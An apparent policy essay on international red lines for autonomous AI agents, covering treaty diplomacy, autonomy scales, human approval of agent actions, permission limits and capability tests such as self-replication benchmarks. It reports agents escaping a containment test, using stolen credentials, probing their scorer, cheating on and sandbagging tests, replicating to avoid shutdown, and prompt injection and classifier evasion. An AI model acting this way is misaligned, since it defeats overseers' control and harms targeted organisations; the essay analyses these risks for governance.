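Testing whether a very capable agent would escape is dangerous if testers give it a real opportunity, because the agent might take it. If they remove every real opportunity, the agent might recognise the test and behave well until its release, so only a failed test would tell them much. A licensing system needs tests that are both safe and informative, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that there may be none for sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They therefore want governments to forbid developers to build such agents.

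Inspecting an agent only once it is finished would be too late, so Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators list the dangerous capabilities, estimate the computing power and other resources needed to build an agent with them, and prohibit development well before it reaches that level. Developers would have to report on the models and resources someone could use to build such an agent.

Events in 2026 fit parts of this argument. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test meant to contain them, and most of them were trying to work out how the scorer judged them. Bengio told a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that tests had shown that leading models can deceive people and know when they are being tested, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. But today's models can't reliably tell whether they are being tested, as when Claude Mythos 5 mistook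 the real internet for a simulation.

The weakest step may be the claim about reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a system's habits during training without necessarily becoming something the system wants. An agent with good habits might then have no interest in seizing the source of its reward. The July agents' attention to the scorer is some evidence against Turner's view, but their task was to get a good score, and they worked for days rather than years. Researchers may also learn to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, which would weaken the claim about testing. They can't do this reliably yet, so the case for a ban stands for now, but governments should revisit the ban as the science improves.

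### The deadline at the end of 2026

The Global Call asked governments to reach an international agreement on operational, enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December, they had not done so, and none of the autumn's public diplomacy seemed likely to produce an agreement in the remaining weeks.

The organisers had suggested that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva in July, produce a document with clear and verifiable red lines. By December, either the General Assembly would consider a resolution inviting negotiations, or willing states would start negotiating a treaty themselves. The Dialogue took place, but the second is not until May 2027.

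The Hugging Face attack made governments take more interest. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that on 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments to agree on red lines and on independent verification. Two weeks later Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 political leaders endorsed. They want UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together whenever AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

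AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In his speech, Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei asked the Council for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons. China's ambassador supported stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, while the American representative opposed a global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

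On 9 November, France brought together companies and governments, which signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down their models "including during training and internal use", which is useful because the July agents were in internal use. But the declaration contains no prohibitions and no shared limit on risk. CeSIA, one of the two organisations behind the Global Call, complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

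Even the number of signatories is unclear. The Dutch government lists nine states, including Britain, and Stanciuc counted six. Two weeks later Emmanuel Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Some states may have joined late. Neither the United States, which took part in the discussions, nor China signed.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework delivered at the end of that period would come almost a year after the Global Call's deadline, and it need not contain any prohibitions. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the summit's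 closing text as a political appeal and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Around the beginning of December, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and insist that humans always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The four guardrails listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* are sensible aims, such as telling the public about risks and letting independent experts check developers' work, but none of them describes a forbidden act.

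Guterres had also set a 2026 deadline, for starting treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. On 21 November, governments in Geneva agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Those talks had been going on for more than a decade, so one year was very little time to reach an agreement on AI in general. When the Global Call appeared, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted that American opposition would keep it from changing much in practice, and so far it has been right.

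The Global Call's organisers point out that smaller states have made treaties without the great powers, as they did with the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. That precedent is less helpful for AI. A country that gives up its own mines makes its own fields safer, but an AI treaty among smaller states would leave out most of the leading developers, which are in the United States and China. Smaller states have some leverage as customers. Macron suggested making agreement with the Paris principles a condition of market access, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to have the right to switch off what they have bought. Both ideas are licence conditions, which currently seem easier to agree on than prohibitions.

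Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch regards a world treaty as a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that negotiations take years while companies carry on, and that the European Union and the United States could enforce their existing laws now, including those against hacking. He is right about the delay, but governments can enforce current laws while negotiating a treaty, and national laws cannot bind developers in countries that choose not to have such laws.

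### Objections to drawing a line at all

Once a limit is set, companies know how far they can go. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of computer chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more and exceeded a certain level of processing power. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and the United States took a year to close this loophole. AI developers would probably respond to a numerical limit on agents in the same way.

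If the law limits only behaviour, for example by forbidding the break-in itself, companies may keep making agents better at breaking in, as long as the agents normally refrain. The damage from a rare failure would then grow each year.

The usual answer is to leave a margin. Cohen and colleagues want the prohibition to start well before the estimated danger, so that a company could work right up to the limit without much risk. This works only if regulators know roughly where the danger begins, and estimates for AI vary widely. But having no limit does not remove the difficulty, because competitors would then push past the dangerous point as well.

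People can also weaken a red line through a series of small steps, none of which seems worth a fight. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go into the water, sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. In Syria, limited sarin attacks in the spring of 2013 came before the far larger one at Ghouta. An AI company might similarly let agents copy themselves between its own servers, then onto a customer's, then onto any machine that a customer's contract could arguably cover.

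This objection is a good reason to prefer a line at zero, since even the first small step then counts as a crossing. It also affects the choice of penalty, because if the only penalty is to close down a large company, officials will be tempted to overlook a minor breach, and the next breach will be a little larger. For the first crossing, a modest penalty that always follows is probably better, with heavier ones in reserve.

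Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, disagree with the approach more fundamentally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they oppose policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. They think such limits will fail because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. They also think that trying to enforce the limits would concentrate AI in a few companies, leaving society badly exposed if one of them made a mistake or lost control of its models.

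They prefer resilience, which means making society better at resisting harm and recovering from it. For example, they would have defenders use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers can use the same AI to find them. Automated bug-finding tools have existed for years and have arguably helped defenders more than attackers. Resilience also works against an agent whose developer ignored every rule.

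The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. Hugging Face shut out the July agents without knowing whose they were. But the agents still obtained private data, and Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, so a small hospital might have done worse.

Resilience also depends on being able to recover, so it suits stolen passwords and broken servers much better than an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control. If they are right, few of its harms will be irreversible and the case for a red line is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues think the danger is serious enough that governments should not wait to find out. The incidents so far cannot settle the disagreement, because people were able to stop all of them.

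The two approaches can also be combined. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets its members keep gas masks and develop antidotes. A ban on agents breaking into computers would likewise let defenders repair software, and it would not restrict who may build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies more strongly to a ban on AI development, which would need tight control over computing power and the people who have it.

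## Defining the line by autonomy

A law against "truly autonomous" agents would need a way to tell how autonomous an agent is. Researchers have proposed several scales, but they disagree about what to measure.

### Three kinds of scale

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs consent for something consequential. An observer can read the logs, but their only control is an emergency off-switch.

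One proposal is for independent bodies to certify an agent's level of autonomy. A developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below a given level, such as consultant, and the certifier would test it. Giving the agent a new tool or using it in a new setting would invalidate the certificate. In the proposed test, the agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it counts as an observer-level agent. Otherwise the tester offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes.

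That test is a flawed basis for law because it partly measures skill. An agent that runs entirely unsupervised but does the job badly would need help to reach the pass mark, so the test would rate it as less autonomous than it is.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale of autonomy on the software instead. At the lowest level, a program prints what the model writes. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between two branches of the program, picks which tools to use, and decides what to do next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. An inspector could check most of this by reading the source code.

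However, source code doesn't reveal how closely anyone supervises the agent. A coding assistant that writes and runs programs is at the top of this scale even if a programmer approves every command. Feng and colleagues would class an agent supervised that closely as approver-level at most. Mitchell and colleagues want to ban only agents that can go beyond limits set by people, so whether the ban covers an ordinary coding assistant depends on what counts as a limit.

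*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes rating agents on autonomy and three other properties: efficacy, the complexity of their goals, and generality, or the range of tasks they can do. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. A program that recommends trades and one that executes trades worth millions may run on the same model with the same goal, but the second has much greater efficacy.

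This describes the danger more fully but is harder to check. An evaluator could estimate goal complexity from how long people take to do the same tasks, but efficacy is largely a matter of judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy with a grid that distinguishes between simulated environments, physical environments, and those the agent can affect only through people. An agent that moves money or breaks into a server acts directly on other software, so it has no obvious place in the grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as a first guide that needs refinement, and a court could not yet rely on them.

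Whether any existing agent counts as fully autonomous depends on the scale used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the competing definitions, repeats the view that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days without anyone approving their steps, which puts them at or near the observer level. Feng and colleagues thought developing agents at this level might be justified in a closed environment, and OpenAI believed its environment was closed.

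### The same model at five levels

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The model, the accounting software and the agent's access to the company's email and bank account stay the same throughout this example. One day, an email that appears to come from a regular supplier gives a new bank account for payment, which is a common form of fraud.

| The clerk's role | What the agent does | What happens to the fraudulent email |
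|---|---|---|
| Operator | Drafts a payment when the clerk asks for one | The clerk decides whether to use the new account |
| Collaborator | Matches invoices to orders while the clerk handles disputes | Either may deal with it, and the clerk can correct the agent |
| Consultant | Plans the month's payments and asks the clerk which suppliers to pay early | The agent may ask whether the supplier has changed banks |
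| Approver | Pays anything up to €5,000 and asks for a click above that | An invoice for €4,900 goes to the fraudster |
| Observer | Pays everything | The clerk may find the payment in the log afterwards |

The furniture maker could move from the fourth row to the fifth by changing a setting, without telling the developer. An autonomy line therefore regulates deployments rather than models. It would bind the companies that use agents. There could be millions of these companies, whereas only a few developers train the most capable models.

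One advantage of regulating deployments is that a law could forbid unsupervised payments and still let the same model sort invoices. Another is that companies already need a way to decide how much freedom each agent gets. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five user roles for this, with stricter controls at the higher levels. Many companies seem to skip the decision. Eric Aldana of Credo AI, which sells software for overseeing AI, told a summit in Berkeley that many agents receive full authority on the day they are deployed, according to redasadki.me's *You cannot send an AI agent to jail* (2026).

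A ban on observer-level agents has the simplicity that Schelling looked for, since either a person has a say or nobody does. But it would be very easy to evade. The furniture maker never makes payments above €1 million, so it could require approval for them and its agent would formally drop to the approver level. Feng and colleagues argue similarly about safety tests that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money carries much the same risk as one that needs none. The ban would therefore achieve little unless people took approval seriously.

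### How people approve agents' actions

The best evidence on this comes from programmers, who adopted agents early, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. For a long time, Claude Code's default was to ask users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

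Many users turn off an agent's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and users approve 97% of the prompts they see.

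A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

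Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a mock environment, and programmers might guard their own files more carefully. The mock setting does not explain why refusals became rarer in longer sessions, although the testers who clicked fastest may also have seen the most prompts. Even if real users are three times as careful as these testers, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

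Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. This may make sense for programming, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It works less well for the furniture maker, whose clerk may not be able to get a payment back.

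### When approval becomes a formality

People who review an agent's requests stop paying attention partly because dangerous requests are rare and careful review takes time. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous. A reviewer would see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days, and could approve everything and be right 99.99% of the time. Thinking about each request for half a minute would take 100 minutes a day. Approval also becomes a formality when the reviewer can't understand the request, or when a refusal holds up work that others are waiting for.

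People seem to take more care over larger and rarer decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections are presumably about taste rather than safety, but the users have at least read the plan. A law could therefore require approval for only a few kinds of action, such as the first payment to a new bank account.

Something then has to recognise those actions when they come up, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem for approver-level agents. They also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier steps.

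A law would also have to specify who may approve an agent's actions. In Feng and colleagues' framework, the "user" can be another AI agent, so the "GO" that one agent gave another during the July attack might have satisfied a rule that required only approval.

Software already makes many of the approval decisions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans have by default used a classifier that blocks actions it classes as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It involves the user if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

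On those figures, a law that required a person to click to approve every action could make agents more dangerous. But a classifier's blind spot affects every customer at once, and an agent may learn to exploit it, as the July agents aimed to do with their scorer. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with made-up cases designed to get past it, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after improvements. Human approval also gives a court someone to question about why the payment went out. A reasonable division would let software review routine actions and have a person review the few that nobody can undo. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run their business.

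### Self-driving cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 the car handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no driver under specified conditions, such as particular streets or good weather, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere without one.

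The driving automation standard J3016 defined who is supposed to be driving at each level, which gave manufacturers and governments a shared vocabulary. American regulators have used it since 2021 to determine which crashes companies must report. The standard also tied each level to stated conditions. An equivalent for agents would have to name the systems and tasks each level covers, such as paying known suppliers through one bank.

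A level in the standard describes the role the manufacturer designed for the driver, not whether the car is safe. Real drivers may not perform that role. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars with a Level 2 system because the system's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive.

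An autonomy line for agents could fail in the same way if the developer designs a product that encourages inattention and the clerk takes the blame. A law can reduce this risk by requiring tests of whether approvers catch planted errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, and not just an approval button.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons negotiators have defined autonomy in words rather than numbered levels. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use.

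The directive therefore specifies which weapons need special review and who conducts it, but not how much human judgement is appropriate. American officials have argued that the level should vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. This flexibility may suit an army, but it would make a poor red line because a commander and a critic could interpret the same wording differently.

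Campaigners wanted a stricter standard, and in 2013 the British group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". It argued that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not exercise such control. The phrase gave governments a shared way to object to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, but it did not specify whether a person must control each attack or may set the limits in advance. Governments have still not agreed on a treaty.

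Article 36's worry was realistic. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one after their equipment wrongly classified both as missiles. The crews were in charge of the batteries but had very little time to question its classifications.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a more concrete approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the others by type of target, area and duration of use. An inspector can check where and for how long a weapon was used more easily than whether its operator had meaningful control. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a limit on their permissions.

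### Limiting permissions instead

The furniture maker could let its agent pay invoices unsupervised but have the bank refuse any payment that exceeds €5,000, takes the monthly total above €50,000, or goes to an account not on a list the agent can't edit. The €4,900 fraud would then fail even if the clerk wasn't watching, because the new account isn't on the list. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a company set permission and autonomy separately, so that an agent may act alone within fixed limits. At a higher level, it may also pass limited authority on to other agents.

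In *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts*, the columnist Gleb Tsipursky suggests making such limits visible in a document that managers can understand without technical help. The document would list what an agent can read and change, whom it can contact, how much it can spend, when its credentials expire and which actions need a named person's approval.

Some permission limits would work better as red lines than others. A spending cap is useful, but there is no obvious amount at which to set it, and a company could evade it by splitting a payment or running a hundred agents, each with its own allowance. The cap would have to apply to the combined spending of all the company's agents. It also wouldn't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as an agent emailing the customer list to a stranger.

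A ban on unsupervised network access would prevent more harm, but an agent could still count as supervised when the person approving its actions isn't paying attention. Read strictly, the ban would also end most of the uses people pay for, including the invoice agent.

The most promising candidate is a ban on self-granted access, under which an agent may not obtain an account, credential or connection that nobody authorised it to have. Like "no gas", it makes no exception for small amounts. It would have covered the July agents' use of stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the furniture maker's agent could comply without losing any useful function. The rule requires a clear record of what people have authorised, which is a good reason to adopt something like Tsipursky's document.

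### Whittaker and Chilson

A ban on agents granting themselves access does not help when users grant them too much. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, has made the best-known case for restricting the access users grant. She debated it with Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, in San Francisco on 22 October in Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?* (2026).

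In Whittaker's example, an agent organising a birthday party needs the user's contacts, calendar, credit card, browser and perhaps Signal messages. It therefore combines access that the phone's operating system normally keeps separate. It also treats ordinary text as possible instructions, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page or an email and the agent may obey it, which is called prompt injection. Whittaker cited an attack that extracted company data from Microsoft's Copilot, and a test of Anthropic's browser agent in which 11% of attacks succeeded despite safeguards.

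Signal's encryption protects messages in transit between phones, but an agent with deep access to a phone can read them once they arrive. Signal president Meredith Whittaker said in Bloomberg's *AI Agents ‘Perilous’ for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026) that "our encryption no longer matters" if someone can hijack such an agent. The messages also belong partly to the user's friends, who never agreed to let the agent read them, so the user's consent alone isn't enough.

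Chilson replied that companies have spent 20 years collecting people's data for their own purposes, and that agents let people use it for themselves. Previously, only the wealthy could hand such chores to an assistant. Agents can also protect privacy, because they can work through the privacy policies and opt-out forms that bore people. That day he had used Meta's agent, Muse, to opt out of five large data brokers with a six-word prompt. He agreed that agents need better security but thought developers would learn how to provide it as people used them. Whittaker answered that most agents don't really belong to their users.

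Chilson is right that the benefits of agents go beyond laziness, but his best example, opting out of data brokers, doesn't need the access that worries Whittaker. It takes a name, contact details and perhaps a confirmation email, not years of private messages. An agent that monitors a family's finances, another of his examples, needs to read the accounts but not make payments from them.

Newer security evidence partly supports his view. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three newer Claude models with the automated check on, and none succeeded. In the same scenarios, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with a comparable check and 19.03% of the time with full access. However, the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and a real attacker would adapt to the current one. The results also suggest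 that safety varies a good deal between products, and a user choosing an agent can't easily see the difference.

Whittaker has said she objects mainly to how companies build agents, according to Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks*. She is not asking for a ban, but she wants app developers to be able to keep agents out. In November 2026 Signal began blocking them where it could. Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* reports that Signal now blocks screenshots on iPhones and, on Android, turns on a similar protection when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. It has no dependable method on Macs, and blocking screenshots does not stop an agent from reading stored files. Signal has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for a proper opt-out.

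That request suggests that a permission rule could work best at the level of the operating system. Three companies control the operating systems on most phones and personal computers, so a legal duty to let apps refuse agents would bind a few firms instead of every user. Banks could enforce spending limits in a similar way. Agents might still break through these barriers, since the July agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes.

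## Defining the line by capability

A red line could be drawn at an agent's ability to break through barriers. This line would apply to the model itself, so it would bind developers rather than the companies that use agents. Developers can also test for this ability before release, whereas a ban on break-ins takes effect only once an agent has broken in somewhere.

### From a dangerous ability to a score

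Defining a red line by capability starts with naming a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network. Testers then build tasks that stand in for it, because they can't try the model on a real company. They set a score, such as success in half of 20 attempts, and decide in advance what happens when a model reaches it. The developer might have to add safeguards, restrict the release or stop work.

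The score is only as informative as the tasks are realistic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

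The two Astra models can do something that Sol can't. But Zero Energy had automated defences and no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because a model may fail for reasons other than inability, such as a poor harness. In late 2024, the best harnesses built by outsiders raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over a basic one, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The testers may also have stopped too early. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power per attempt changes the measured capability.

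A model might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted. However, models can sandbag when told to, and AISI cautions that its monitors might miss it.

For these reasons, AISI treats its results as a minimum. But a pass can also mislead, because a model may complete a task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of using the skill the task is meant to test. Every model that AISI has checked for cheating tried to cheat. A regulator would therefore need to examine how a model succeeded as well as how often.

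A law has to specify whether developers must stop only when a test shows the dangerous ability, or may proceed only once they have ruled it out. The first rule gives an advantage to a developer who tests half-heartedly. Under the second, a developer has to show that the model still fails at something essential to that ability when skilled testers do their best to help it succeed.

### Has AI crossed the self-replication line?

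Self-replication means that a system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. The Beijing statement and many other lists of red lines include it, because an operator can switch off one computer but may never find copies on hundreds of others.

In December 2024, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed this line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes their tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers put each model in a harness and told it to replicate itself on the local device. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, and neither ever refused. Both were weaker than the leading models of the time, which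 OpenAI and Google had rated at the lowest level of risk for self-replication.

The set-up made copying much easier than escaping would be. The models received an explicit instruction to copy themselves, a folder containing their own files and a machine powerful enough to run two copies. They didn't have to steal anything, pay for anything or hide. In an earlier round, a system copied itself to a second computer on a local network, but the researchers controlled that computer too. They also reported that a system could avoid shutdown by replicating, but they had added code instructing it to replicate first. With only ten trials, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

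Whether these trials crossed a red line depends on how the line is worded. A law against copies on computers that the operator does not control would not cover them. The Beijing text concerns copying without human approval and help, and the researchers approved the copying by ordering it. The trials showed that fairly weak models could work out the steps and fix errors without help, but gave little information about whether the models could escape anyone's control.

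AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, is a benchmark of 20 evaluations that divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's own trained parameters, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running while avoiding human control. The tasks include passing an identity check and setting up copies that can copy themselves again across a network. AISI ran them in closed environments, with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible.

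The best of the seven models in that first study scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. The model had ten tries at each task and passed if it succeeded once, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would pass about half the time. This is a sensible way to score an escape, where one success may be enough, but in the real world the failed attempts might alert someone. All the models failed the identity check, and they struggled to keep copies running or to get past realistic protection around a model's parameters.

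AISI claims only that a model that cannot do all these tasks probably cannot replicate by itself. A model that can do each task separately might still fail to combine them. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up to the Fudan study, makes a similar point to defend testing the whole process at once, and presents its own test as the first to do so. But the Fudan test covered the whole process in an easy setting, while RepliBench tested harder parts separately. AISI has named a complete test with realistic security as future work.

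On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought these models unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, because they would have to complete several steps in order, undetected. A system with one attempt and a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. The models were also weakest at the later stages, installing copies and keeping them running. By the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

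Those scores are more than a year old, and the 2026 models are much better at hacking, which could help them steal a model's parameters. The Zero Energy result makes that part of replication look more feasible. But breaking into a network for 15 hours is different from keeping a hidden copy running for months, and the computing power a large model needs is expensive and hard to hide.

### Time horizons

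A test of replication or hacking covers one ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a more general measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long an agent can run on its own, and agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

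To calculate a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the curve gives a chance of success of 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 20% for an eight-hour task and 80% for a half-hour task. The same model's horizon at 80% reliability is therefore only half an hour.

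When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. If a model completes nearly every task, there is little data on where its success rate falls to half, so the estimate depends on how far METR extends the curve beyond its tasks. The human completion times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out reductions anywhere from zero to 60%.

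A statute that banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours would depend on a number that nobody can currently measure well. New tasks could fix this for a while, though a company near the limit would have a strong interest in which tasks METR chose.

Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR (2026), which also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. A long horizon is a good reason for a regulator to examine a model more closely, but it would be a poor basis for a prohibition because it doesn't identify a dangerous ability.

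### The companies' own thresholds

Frontier developers already publish capability thresholds. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as rewritten in February 2026.

| Company | Cyber-attack | AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: doing the latter for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | High: as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, for example a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards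 during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | AI progress well above its historical rate, or full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Stronger security, and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold | Full automation or dramatic acceleration of the work of large, top-tier research teams | Published risk reports and safety plans |

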